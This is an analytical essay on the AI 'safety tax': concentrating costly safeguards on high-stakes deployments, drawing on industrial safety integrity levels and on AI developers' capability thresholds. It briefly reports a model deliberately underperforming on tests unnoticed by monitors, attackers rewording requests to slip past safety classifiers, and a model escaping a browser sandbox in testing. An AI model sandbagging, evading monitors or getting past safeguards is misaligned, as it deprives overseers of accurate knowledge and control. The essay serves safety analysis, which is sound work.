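# Accepting measured capability losses for safety in only the highest-stakes deployments

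## Why pay for safety only where the stakes are highest

Many measures that make machines and software safer also make them slower, more expensive or less able to do their job. Having a second person check every step takes time, and a filter that stops dangerous requests to an AI system also stops some harmless ones. These drawbacks are usually worth accepting when a failure could kill people, but usually not when it would mean ten minutes of rework. Some industries therefore sort their equipment and operations by what a failure would do, and reserve the measures with the largest drawbacks for those where it would do the most harm. AI developers face the same choice under commercial pressure, because a developer who applies such measures to everything may lose customers to a rival who doesn't.

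Suppose a company lets any manager pay a bill of up to $10,000 alone but requires two signatures above that. The second signature is a *mitigation*, a measure that lowers the chance or size of a harm, such as theft or a mistyped invoice. A mitigation's *capability cost* is what it takes away in task success, speed, money or refused legitimate requests. Here, bills wait for the second signature, and the second manager occasionally rejects a valid one. The *safety tax* is the total extra cost of a safer system compared with the same system without the mitigation. Payments above $10,000 form a *tier*. For AI, a tier is a class of deployments that must all have the same set of mitigations, where a deployment is one system at work in one setting. The $10,000 line is the *threshold*, the stated condition that moves a payment or deployment from one tier to another. Two signatures would be excessive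 for a coffee order, but that doesn't make the second signature wasteful for large payments.

Engineers outside AI have long made such trades. Kernel page-table isolation (KPTI), an operating-system change, blocks a processor flaw called Meltdown but slows some workloads. An air gap means that a protected system has no network connection to less trusted ones. Safety integrity levels (SILs) are four grades of required reliability for safety functions in industrial plants, such as automatic shutdowns.

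### Paying the tax or reducing it

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want, worried about this tradeoff before they had a name for it. In 2017 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, now on the Alignment Forum. He argued that a careful project to build a very advanced AI would take at least 50% longer than one that cut every corner, or two years longer, whichever was less. He drew analogies to space probes, hospital equipment and secure operating systems, and to NASA, which wrote almost bug-free software for some projects at 100 times the cost per line.

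According to Wiktionary, the first recorded use of "alignment tax" was in an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". It is also called a "safety tax" in the glossary entry *Alignment Tax* on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of this discussion. The entry includes developer time, extra computing and lost performance in the tax, as well as money. It also describes two extremes. If there is no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe system, but at the maximum tax a safe system can do nothing at all, so the choice is between an unsafe system and none.

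Christiano saw two ways to deal with anything in between. Companies and governments can become willing to accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it by favouring kinds of AI that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align.

Early measurements gave some hope that making models safer need not make them less capable. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Amanda Askell and colleagues tested models that they had steered towards helpful, honest and harmless answers. Small models became much worse at programming, but larger ones became slightly better. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) went further and argued that alignment methods can make models more capable. Its main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its answers), which companies with little interest in safety had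 adopted because it made their models more useful. A commenter objected that the method still makes a model less useful when it teaches the model to refuse requests, and that raters told to reward only helpfulness would probably produce a more capable model. That seems right, so a method can make models more useful on average even if its strictest part makes them less useful.

In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) analyses mathematically how low the tax can go, assuming that a neural network represents safety and each capability as directions in a space of many dimensions. The tax rate τ is the squared length of the projection of a unit vector in the safety direction onto the space that the capability directions span. At τ = 0, safety can improve without any loss of capability. At τ = 1, any gain in safety reduces capability. In between, a developer who refuses to give up any capability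 can still get a fraction √(1 − τ) of the largest possible safety gain, which is 90% when τ is 0.19. Part of τ comes from packing many concepts into limited room, and this part shrinks as networks grow, provided that the number of capabilities grows more slowly than the room. The rest comes from real overlap between what is dangerous and what is useful, which larger networks don't remove. These results depend on the assumption about directions. Even so, the second part is unlikely to be zero in biology or computer security, where the same knowledge serves attack and defence.

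The safety tax may also change as systems become more capable. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) models the tax as a function of a technology's capability level, which can represent both ongoing safety burdens and problems that only need to be solved once.

Why care so much about a cheap solution? Because developers adopt cheap ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gives two measures of a technique's safety tax, the complexity of putting it into practice and the loss of general capability, and expects developers to pick up techniques that score low on both. Jan Leike, who led safety work at OpenAI at the time, explained the commercial side in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). Customers who reach a model over the internet can switch supplier easily, so even a 10% tax might be prohibitive. Leike's example was DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with stricter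 safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption than either. (The products differed in other ways too, as Leike admitted, so this is weak evidence about the safeguards.)

Cheaper safety may not be enough either. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces a tool based on a model of AI competition by Robert Trager and colleagues. It opens with a scenario in which researchers find a cheap way to align many systems and everyone learns of it, yet some years later the systems on the market are as risky as before. This can happen if competitors spend the savings on more performance.

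### A high tax on a few tasks

Another option is to accept a very high safety tax, but only rarely. In *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, a forum post from June, Gooen (2026) proposes reserving expensive, specialised AI agents for the small fraction of tasks that carry catastrophic risk and running everything else as usual. The proposal responds to the standard commercial objection that a laboratory that spends heavily on safety gets undercut by one that doesn't. That objection typically assumes that the laboratory bears the expense on every action.

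The arithmetic is short. Let an ordinary task cost 1. If a share *f* of tasks gets a treatment that multiplies its cost by *m*, the average task costs (1 − *f*) + *f* × *m*, which equals 1 + *f* × (*m* − 1). So:

added cost = share of tasks treated × (cost multiple − 1)

Making 0.1% of tasks cost 100 times as much would raise the total cost by 0.001 × 99 = 0.099, or 9.9%, which Gooen rounds to 10%. Applying the same treatment to every task would raise it by 9,900%.

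The "minus 1" is easy to forget, and Leike left it out of an earlier calculation of the same kind. A developer can improve answers by generating four and keeping the best. Leike put the tax of doing this on 10% of tasks at 40%, but the correct figure is 30%, because the developer would have generated one of the four answers anyway.

| Share of tasks treated | Added cost at 2 times the cost | At 10 times | At 100 times |
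|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 9.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 9% | 99% |
| 10% | 10% | 90% | 990% |

Gooen's summary gives the share of tasks as "<1%", and the worked example uses 0.1%. At 100 times the usual cost per task, treating 0.1% of tasks adds about a tenth to the total bill, while treating close to 1% can nearly double it. If Leike is right that a 10% tax is already dangerous in a competitive market, a treatment at 100 times the cost could be used on only about one task in a thousand, and a treatment at 10 times the cost on about one in ninety.

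The formula also treats all tasks as the same size, when it should use the treated tasks' share of spending. Gooen's first example of critical work is the development and deployment of frontier AI models, which presumably involves much larger tasks than the average request. If the treated tasks are each ten times the average size, 0.1% of tasks accounts for 1% of the computing, and the added cost is back at 99%.

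These are running costs. Leike separates the performance tax, which can be expressed as extra computing per answer, from the development tax (researchers, data, training) and the time it takes to get a safe model to market. Using the safe model only where the stakes are highest does little to reduce the last two. An agent that handles one task in a thousand has to earn back its whole development cost on that one task, unless governments or other funders step in.

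Gooen suggests that spending 100 times as much would mostly buy more computing when a model is used, along the lines of the control research at Redwood Research, which studies how to limit the damage an untrustworthy AI system could do. It could also buy a different model, built for transparency or vetted far more heavily. Leike had already suggested that such multiples might be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research, because they don't compete for customers. If that research costs 1% of what a new model costs to develop, a 1,000% tax raises it to 11%, so a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be tolerable.

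### Finding the dangerous tasks

All of this holds only if someone can identify or confine the dangerous tasks, and if most of the risk lies in those tasks.

Gooen thinks the first is within reach. Some cases look obvious. For example, moving a large corporation's database is more critical than moving a local one. Price might also help sort them. If a company offered a more robust agent at 100 times the price, Gooen expects that customers would buy it for some of their most important work. They probably would to prevent their own losses, but they have much less reason to pay for protection against disasters that fall on other people, which are the AI disasters that people worry about most.

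Confinement requires less foresight. Companies give a few trusted people direct access to the bank account, and everyone else sends in a request. An AI developer could similarly route critical steps through a small, well-guarded amount of computing. Gooen even imagines restricting certain decisions in AI development to vetted, perhaps government-approved, agents, but grants that this could go badly. The 9.9% holds only if tasks are sorted perfectly, since each harmless task placed in the strict tier adds to the total loss and each dangerous task left out of it goes unprotected.

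Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence on how large the share might be. It sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running code or sending a message, by agents built on the company's Claude models. Claude rated most of the calls low-risk and judged 0.8% to be irreversible. Handling that 0.8% at 10 times the usual cost would raise the total cost by 7.2%, and at 100 times by 79%. The share that could lead to catastrophe may be far smaller, because even an email to a customer counts as irreversible. The 0.8% may also leave out some dangerous activity, because the study looked at actions one at a time and could not detect harm that builds up over a sequence of innocent-looking steps. The share will also change over time. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and Anthropic expects riskier uses to become more common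 as agents spread to other fields.

The second condition is more fragile. If a treatment removes 95% of the risk in the tasks it covers, and those tasks hold 90% of all risk, total risk falls by 85.5%. If they hold only 20%, it falls by 19% for the same money. Gooen concedes that risk could be spread too widely for concentrating safety spending to work, but doesn't expect it to be and is open to persuasion. Risk would be spread that widely if, for example, an AI system slipped small flaws into thousands of routine programming jobs.

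Yudkowsky had made a stronger version of the point in 2017. He argued that a cautious project has to overengineer everything, because nobody knows in advance which part will fail. Nobody could have reinforced only the O-rings, the rubber seals on the Space Shuttle's boosters, because nobody knew they would be the part to fail. His argument is about the parts of one new system. Gooen's proposal is about the uses of many systems, and people often know which uses would be disastrous even when they don't know which part will break. The argument therefore doesn't rule out concentrating safety measures on the highest-stakes uses. It does apply inside the strict tier, where it is a reason to prefer broad protection to a few clever patches.

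Gooen expects some readers to find the idea obvious, close to folk wisdom, and notes that people already use different models and amounts of computing for different tasks. A less obvious implication is that if a tax of 10 or 100 times is acceptable in the highest-stakes deployments, methods that look far too expensive for general use deserve research now.

However, developers may not adopt a safety measure even if it sacrifices little usefulness overall. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* distinguishes situations where developers weigh safety against lost usefulness from those where they respond mainly to outside pressure from regulators, staff or the public. Under such pressure, a measure succeeds because it is easy to explain or verify, or because some group likes it, and a small average loss across deployments is only one point in its favour.

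A reader commenting on *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* asked what the "top *n*%" was ranked by. If it was risk, the reader wrote, developers already run classifiers (models that look for dangerous use) on every prompt. If it was capability, they already put fewer controls on Anthropic's small Haiku model than on its much stronger Mythos. Gooen replied that classifiers mainly refuse openly hazardous requests, such as how to make a bomb, while the post was about tasks where the agent needs to be robust, such as work on a production database, and especially one belonging to the US nuclear weapons programme. These examples distinguish hazardous requests from tasks that need a robust agent well enough, but they don't provide a scale, so two engineers relying on them could easily put the same hospital scheduling system in different tiers.

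## Rating the stakes with safety integrity levels

Chemical plants and refineries do have such a scale for the automatic functions that close a valve or stop a pump when something goes wrong. It comes from two standards of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in any industry, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process industries such as chemicals and oil refining.

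Engineers start with the plant and its ordinary control system, list the ways these could cause harm, and compare each risk with what they consider tolerable. If a risk is too high, they can redesign the plant or add a *safety function*, such as a trip that shuts the inlet valve when a tank is nearly full. As Redmill explains in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (2000), the specification of a safety function under IEC 61508 has two parts: what the function must do, and its SIL, which is how reliably it must do it.

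### The four bands

Most emergency functions go unused for months. For a function that the plant needs no more than once a year, the standard uses the average probability of failure on demand, the chance that the function fails when needed. The bands below come from the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), and the hourly rates come from Redmill.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour (continuous use) |
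|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1–0.01 | 10–100 times | 10⁻⁵–10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 0.01–0.001 | 100–1,000 times | 10⁻⁶–10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 0.001–0.0001 | 1,000–10,000 times | 10⁻⁷–10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001–0.00001 | 10,000–100,000 times | 10⁻⁸–10⁻⁹ |

The last column is for functions that work continuously or that the plant needs more than once a year. Its figures are 10,000 times smaller than the probabilities in the second column because a year has roughly 10,000 hours.

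### Layer of protection analysis

Part 5 of the standard, the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), describes several ways to set a level, some numerical and some not. The process industries mostly use layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, which takes one accident at a time. For a fuel tank, it might go like this:

1. Describe the accident. The tank overflows, the vapour catches fire and a worker dies.
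2. Estimate how often something starts it. The level controller fails dangerously 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years.
3. Give credit for other protections. An alarm prompts an operator to stop the pump in nine cases out of ten, which leaves 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 accidents a year.
4. Set a tolerable frequency. The company decides on 0.00002 a year, or once in 50,000 years.
5. Divide the tolerable frequency by the remaining one. The answer, 0.00002 ÷ 0.01 = 0.002, is the highest acceptable probability of failure for a new automatic shutdown, and it falls in SIL 2.

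In general:

required probability of failure = tolerable frequency ÷ (starting frequency × failure probabilities of the other protections)

If several causes can start the accident, the analyst works out the remaining frequency for each and adds them up before dividing. If the result is above 0.1, the plant doesn't need a SIL-rated function.

Now suppose the company had chosen a target of 0.000005 a year, or once in 200,000 years. The shutdown could then fail at most 0.0005 of the time, which is SIL 3. Making the target four times stricter moves the function up a tier, though the tank, the alarm and the operator are the same as before.

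Real targets differ by much more than a factor of four. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, report that similar sites with similar hazards use targets that are sometimes orders of magnitude apart. For an accident that kills one person, they propose 0.0001 a year at an existing site and 0.00001 at a new one. According to Beedle (2020), in *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA*, companies very often choose 0.000001. With these three targets, the shutdown in the example would need SIL 1, SIL 2 and SIL 3 respectively, although each answer falls exactly on the edge of its band. (How to choose a tolerable risk is a separate problem, which comes up again with thresholds for accepting a cost.)

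The third step also leaves plenty of room for judgement. Slides from Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) give two rules for it. A protection must be able to prevent the accident, and it must be independent of the other protections and of the event that starts the accident. An alarm that relies on the broken level sensor therefore gets no credit.

Beedle shows how much the answer can depend on such rules. In his example, a pressure vessel can overfill because its level controller fails (0.1 times a year) or because an operator makes a mistake during start-up (0.2 times a year). A relief valve fails one time in a hundred. A worker is nearby a tenth of the time, except at start-up, when the operator is always there. An alarm and a pressure controller each stop nine in ten of the operator's mistakes, but they are not counted against a failure of the level controller because they share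 its control system. Together, these figures give 0.00012 deaths a year. To meet a target of 0.000001, the vessel needs a shutdown with a failure probability of 0.0083, which is only just SIL 2.

Beedle then changes the assumptions. If the analyst assumes that a worker is always nearby, the shutdown needs SIL 3. If the pressure controller is on a separate circuit card, it is arguably independent enough to count as protection against both causes, and SIL 1 is enough. If operators also use that controller every six weeks, they will notice when it breaks, and the vessel needs no SIL-rated shutdown at all. The calculated risk is 4,000 times lower under the most realistic assumptions than under the strictest.

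The best solution in this case was to fit a different impeller to the feed pump rather than improve the shutdown. The pressure would then stay too low to burst the vessel. A team that went straight from a SIL 2 rating to buying SIL 2 equipment would have missed this option.

### Working backwards to a cheaper level

An analyst who knows what the company wants to spend can start from the cheaper level and look for assumptions that justify it. Some evidence of how analysts use this freedom comes from Britain after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, where a petrol tank had been overfilled. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 analyses that fuel storage companies had sent to the safety regulator.

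They found many errors that made the risk look smaller. One company multiplied its risk by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for its fire alarm and emergency procedures. Neither is a legitimate credit in LOPA, and together they reduce the calculated risk tenfold, which is equal to one SIL. Other analyses counted low staffing twice, first as a smaller chance that anyone would be near the fire and then as a smaller chance that anyone would die. Only one of the 15 analyses tested how its result depended on its assumptions, and it varied just one of them. Before credit for alarms and trips, the estimated frequency of the accident ranged from about once in 26 years to once in 4.7 million years. The sites and fuels differed, but probably not enough to explain that range.

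However, the companies didn't generally choose the lowest level that their figures allowed. Eleven of the 15 analyses named SIL 2 as the target. In eight of these, the figures required only SIL 1 or no SIL at all, and in one they required SIL 3. The company in that last case was the one that had claimed credit for training, but the reviewers still considered SIL 2 reasonable because some of its other figures were too pessimistic. These companies knew that a regulator would read their work soon after a disaster, so this is weak evidence about what happens when nobody is checking.

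Equipment designers also work backwards. One way to meet the standard for SIL 3 requires three shutoff valves in series if less than 60% of a valve's failures are safe or detectable, and two otherwise. PTQ (2024), a refining industry magazine, notes that designers and manufacturers have therefore always tried to prove that their valves reach 60%. The threshold may lead to better valves, but it also gives everyone involved a reason to classify doubtful failures as safe.

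One remedy is a minimum level that no calculation can lower. Britain's post-Buncefield policy on fuel tanks calls for automatic overfill protection that is separate from the tank's gauging system and rated SIL 1 or above (UKOPA, 2025).

### What a higher level requires and costs

Even SIL 1 requires, according to Redmill, a standard quality system, repeatable and documented development, thorough testing, a record of all decisions and an independent assessment. Higher SILs add more rigorous methods and usually need redundancy, such as two level sensors, either of which can trigger the shutdown alone. Operators also have to test the function regularly, because a broken trip can look the same as a working one until it is needed.

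The calculation can also leave out errors by the people who look after the equipment. The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, found that more than 95% of the SIL calculations it had reviewed ignored specific human errors, including those during maintenance and restarts. It concludes that functions sold as SIL 2 or SIL 3 may perform no better than SIL 1. The consultancy sells advice on human error, so it has an interest in this finding, but the basic point is hard to dispute. If a technician leaves a trip disabled one time in 200, the trip can't be better than SIL 2, however good its components are.

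Published figures for the added cost of a higher SIL are scarce, and most come from companies that sell equipment or advice. Yokogawa's *Right-Size Your Safety Instrumented Systems* gives no figure, saying only that a higher SIL raises the price, often more than proportionally. Beedle looks instead at how much a company could justify spending. Once the frequency of a single-death accident is down to 0.00001 a year, cost-benefit analysis typically supports only about £4,000 of further protection, so the next SIL is probably not worth buying.

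Aviation has better numbers, at least for software. Its standard, DO-178C, has levels from E (no effect on safety) to A (catastrophic). In *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits*, Hilderman estimates that level D software costs 15% more than ordinary commercial software of medium quality, and that level C takes 35% more effort than level D. Levels B and A add only a little more. Multiplying the first two increases puts level C about 55% above ordinary software, which doesn't fit well with the paper's overall range of 25–40%. Solcept, a Swiss engineering company, lists another estimate by Hilderman. In that one, moving from uncertified safety software to level D adds 40%, and moving from D to B adds another 30%, for a total of 82%. It also puts uncertified safety software at 3.15 times the cost of basic development, so level B costs about 5.7 times as much as basic development.

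If these estimates are roughly right, strict software costs between about 1.6 and 6 times as much as ordinary software, depending on how much care goes into the ordinary software. That is less than the 10 or 100 times in Gooen's proposal for AI agents, but at 5.7 times the cost, holding a tenth of a company's software to the strict standard would add 47% to its total software cost. Level A also requires 100 times the reliability of level B, and Hilderman says that most of this has to come from redundant hardware, which greatly increases the cost of the product.

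### Levels for cars and aircraft

LOPA requires an estimate of how often things go wrong, but a developer can instead rate a system solely by how bad its failure would be, as avionics developers do. SAE International's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) explains that each system gets one of five failure categories, from "catastrophic" to "no effect", and that the category determines its level, from A to E.

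British carmakers did something similar in a 1994 guideline that Redmill describes. It was too hard to predict how many people a fault would kill, so they rated faults by how much control the driver would lose. The levels ran from 0, for a fault that was merely a nuisance, to 4, for one that made the car uncontrollable. The guideline gave acceptable failure rates in words, such as "extremely improbable", because nobody could measure such low rates for software.

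The current car standard, ISO 26262, has levels from A to D, with D the strictest. The scales differ across industries. According to *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), aviation levels run from about one failure in a thousand hours to one in a billion, while car levels start at about one in a million. Aviation also reverses the order of the letters, so a "level A" system in an aircraft is among the most critical rather than the least.

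Some standards let engineers split one strict requirement into two laxer ones. Under the British defence standard that Redmill describes, two independent SIL 3 components can form a SIL 4 function if the part that combines them is SIL 4. ISO 26262 allows a comparable split, called ASIL decomposition. This can save a lot of money, because two components built to a lower level may cost less than one built to a higher level.

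The saving depends on the components failing independently. If two components each fail on 1% of demands and their failures are independent, both fail together on 0.01% of demands, the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4. But if a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, such as the same power supply or the same mistake in the specification, both fail together on about 0.11% of demands, which is only SIL 2. Redmill heard an engineer working under IEC 61508 say that "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3", and calls such general claims dangerous.

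### Does software have a failure rate?

Engineers can count how often valves stick, but software doesn't wear out. It fails when an input exposes a mistake that was there from the beginning. Testing can find such mistakes, but Redmill argues that showing that a complex program fails as rarely as the SIL bands require would take impractically long. The standards therefore prescribe development methods for each level. A lecture slide by Johnson, in *Safety Integrity Levels*, calls this a circular argument, because developers follow a recommended process when nobody can measure the failure rate, and then have no way to measure whether the process worked.

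Bishop (2005) goes further in *SILs and Software* and sees "no technical basis" for linking the recommended methods to the failure rates. He checked the link with data from a project that followed a SIL 1 process to produce a 200,000-line program. The developers had found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous. Bishop used the rate at which they were finding new ones to estimate that one or two dangerous faults remained when operational testing began.

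He then used a formula that turns remaining faults into a worst-case failure rate. If *N* faults remain, testing lasts *T* hours, and developers fix each fault the first time it causes a failure, then:

failure rate ≤ *N* ÷ (2.718 × *T*)

After 1,060 hours of testing, this gives a dangerous failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours at worst. SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures, so the guarantee was at least 35 times too weak. The equipment went on to run for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, which suggests that the formula is pessimistic but is far too short to demonstrate SIL 1. (The system was still safe enough, because other protections covered its failures.)

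The number of dangerous faults also depends on the program's size. Bishop expects that the same process would leave about 0.05 dangerous faults in a program of 10,000 lines, which means roughly a one in twenty chance that the program has one. He considers this good enough for SIL 1, but his limit assumes 10,000 hours of testing. With the real project's 1,060 hours, the formula gives a lower limit of only about 58,000 hours between dangerous failures.

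Defenders of the standards reply that a SIL was never meant to measure software. According to Redmill, the numbers were meant to set targets, determine how much rigour a project needs and give industries a common reference, and better measurement might one day make them testable. An article in the ILO Encyclopaedia describes the draft of IEC 61508 as a framework for identifying the possible causes of failure, including errors in the specification and the software. ABB, which sells safety systems, calls the evidence for a SIL "far more than a quantitative exercise", because it also covers the system's architecture and the measures against design mistakes.

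This is a good defence of SILs as a rule for how much care to take. It doesn't justify the inference Redmill warns against, that a system is SIL 3 because its supplier followed the process for SIL 3. Bishop suggests defining software levels by how many dangerous faults are likely to remain, and asking developers for evidence that their methods get the number that low. That could at least be checked against experience.

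### What carries over to AI

*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reads IEC 61508 as recommending against AI at SIL 2 and above, because AI can make a system harder to understand, predict and test. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) notes that the standard treats AI as a means of correcting faults in a control system, which is a much narrower use than having a model perform the safety function itself.

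Some researchers have tried to give AI components a failure rate anyway. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) proposes dividing a SIL's hourly limit on dangerous failures by the number of requests per hour to get the acceptable chance that an output is dangerous. With a limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours and 1,000 requests an hour, at most one output in a billion could be dangerous. Its example is a model that estimates the distance to an object, with errors that follow a normal distribution, but a chatbot's errors don't follow such a simple distribution.

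Another approach is to rely on operating experience. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* puts the requirement at 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. One machine would need over 340 years to reach the SIL 1 figure. An AI model running as 100,000 copies could reach it in 30 hours and the SIL 4 figure in about four months. But the hours only count if conditions stay the same, which is also an assumption of Bishop's formula. A new version of the model, a new tool or a new kind of user can make the old record irrelevant.

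Adversaries deliberately break the assumption. If a safeguard classifier misses one dangerous request in 1,000 in testing, it looks like SIL 2. But if every rewording of a request had the same independent chance of getting through, someone who tried 1,000 rewordings would succeed 63% of the time. A skilled attacker who learns from each refusal would do better, and can then share the wording that worked. A weakness in a refinery's shutdown system doesn't make leaks more frequent. With a deliberate attacker, however, both the frequency of attempts and the probability that the safeguard fails can rise once an attack looks worthwhile, so multiplying the original estimates can understate the risk.

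The same applies to credit for several protections. Two classifiers trained on the same data may miss the same requests, and an attacker will look for them. A classifier, an identity check and a human approval are better candidates for separate credit, though an attacker might still steal an account and deceive the approver.

The rest of the method doesn't need a failure rate. Redmill objects to phrases such as "a SIL 3 pump" because a level belongs to a safety function in a particular plant. AI developers can likewise rate deployments rather than models. For the hospital scheduling system, two engineers could write down the worst plausible accident, what might start it, and which protections would still work if the model failed. They might disagree about the tier, but they would know whether they disagreed about the harm or about a protection, such as whether a nurse would notice a cancelled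 operation in time. They could also look for the equivalent of the smaller impeller, such as letting the system propose changes but not make them.

They would also have to consider what harm the safeguard itself could cause. Redmill's example is a fire system that floods a room full of people with smothering agent when there is no fire. An AI safeguard that locks staff out of the hospital's schedule during an emergency fails in the same way, and a safeguard that misses fewer attacks may fail this way more often.

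For assigning the tier, the avionics approach of rating by severity suits AI better than LOPA, at least until developers have failure rates that stay accurate when attackers are trying to cause failures. Its drawback is that it treats a remote possibility of catastrophe the same as a likely one, so more deployments end up in the strict tier.

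## Deciding which AI deployments belong in the strict tier

A developer can keep the strict tier small by rating the model's capability, the user, the task, and the setting (what the model can access and who relies on it). AI companies already use all four ratings in some form. Any of the ratings can be wrong, and people who want to avoid the strict tier can manipulate them.

### What the model can do

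Capability is the usual starting point, because a developer can test a model before anyone uses it. The developer names something dangerous, such as helping to make a biological weapon, checks whether the model can do it, and adds safeguards if it can. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has four thresholds of this kind.

| Threshold | When a model crosses it | What Anthropic plans |
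|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | It could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to get and use weapons with catastrophic potential | Safeguard classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for reporting weaknesses, security against theft of the model |
| New chemical and biological weapons | It could replace the rare world-class specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers on early detection |
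| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely on it heavily, it has wide access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Regular reports on the model's abilities and behaviour, the monitoring in place and the overall risk |
| Automated research | It could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI does the research | Complete logs of AI development, ambitious security research, alignment tests, outside review |

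Doubling the speed of progress means making two years of progress in one, which is a higher bar than it may seem. If more computing and better methods normally multiply a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, they would have to multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81 in the same time.

Anthropic also lists stricter measures that it wants the whole industry to adopt. For new weapons, for example, a developer should make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to bypass its safeguards reliably. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet all these standards if other developers don't, because rivals with weaker protections could then determine how fast AI development moves.

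OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability. High capability can amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability can open unprecedented new ones. The 2025 *Preparedness Framework* applies these levels to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model with High capability needs safeguards before release, and a model with Critical capability also needs them during development.

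OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was its first model at this level.

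*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the framework isn't much of a commitment because it doesn't set a required level of assurance. OpenAI said it released Astra because its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but that standard doesn't specify how sure the company has to be, whereas a safety integrity level comes with a failure rate.

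The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds, called critical capability levels, for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Before releasing a model that reaches one, the company reviews a written case that the risk is manageable. For the most advanced AI research abilities, it extends this review to large-scale internal use.

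Developers can test whether a model has crossed such a line. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On that test, Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In another test, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

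Leaked answers make a model look more capable than it is, but careless testing can make it look less capable. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step (Anthropic, 2026). By February 2026, the company found it increasingly hard to rule out that its best models had crossed a threshold for AI research, and thought the judgement more subjective than it would like. A model might also hide what it can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without its monitors noticing. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so this is evidence about what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do.

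The developer too has reason to want a low rating, because it has a product to sell, and it also chooses the tests and judges the results. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

One partial remedy is to apply the safeguards when a developer can no longer rule out that a model has crossed the line. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that Astra had reached this point. The company tightened its internal controls 25 days before announcing that the model was Critical. The rule makes developers less tempted to leave a test inconclusive, because an unclear result leads to more safeguards instead of fewer.

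Training compute is much easier to measure than capability, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal duties under the EU's AI Act, relies on compute thresholds. These can be applied before anyone has tested the model. But a developer with better methods can reach the same capability with less compute, so more dangerous models gradually fall below a fixed threshold.

Even a perfect capability rating would not measure how often a model carries out the requests it is able to complete. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with extra training for security work. Both models are rated High, below Critical, so a tier based only on capability would treat them the same. Yet Sol completed 1.5% of a set of advanced hacking requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%.

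### Who is using it

OpenAI deals with this difference by rating the user. In February 2026 it began a *trusted access* scheme, which gives vetted users fewer restrictions than the public. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains the reason with the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". The same request could come from a programmer who wants to fix the flaws or from a thief who wants to use them.

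In August the company reorganised the scheme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI now gives access as follows:

| Access | Who can have it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Everyone | Nothing: the usual safeguards apply, and the models still help with secure coding and patching |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved adults, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on older models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, for work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins |
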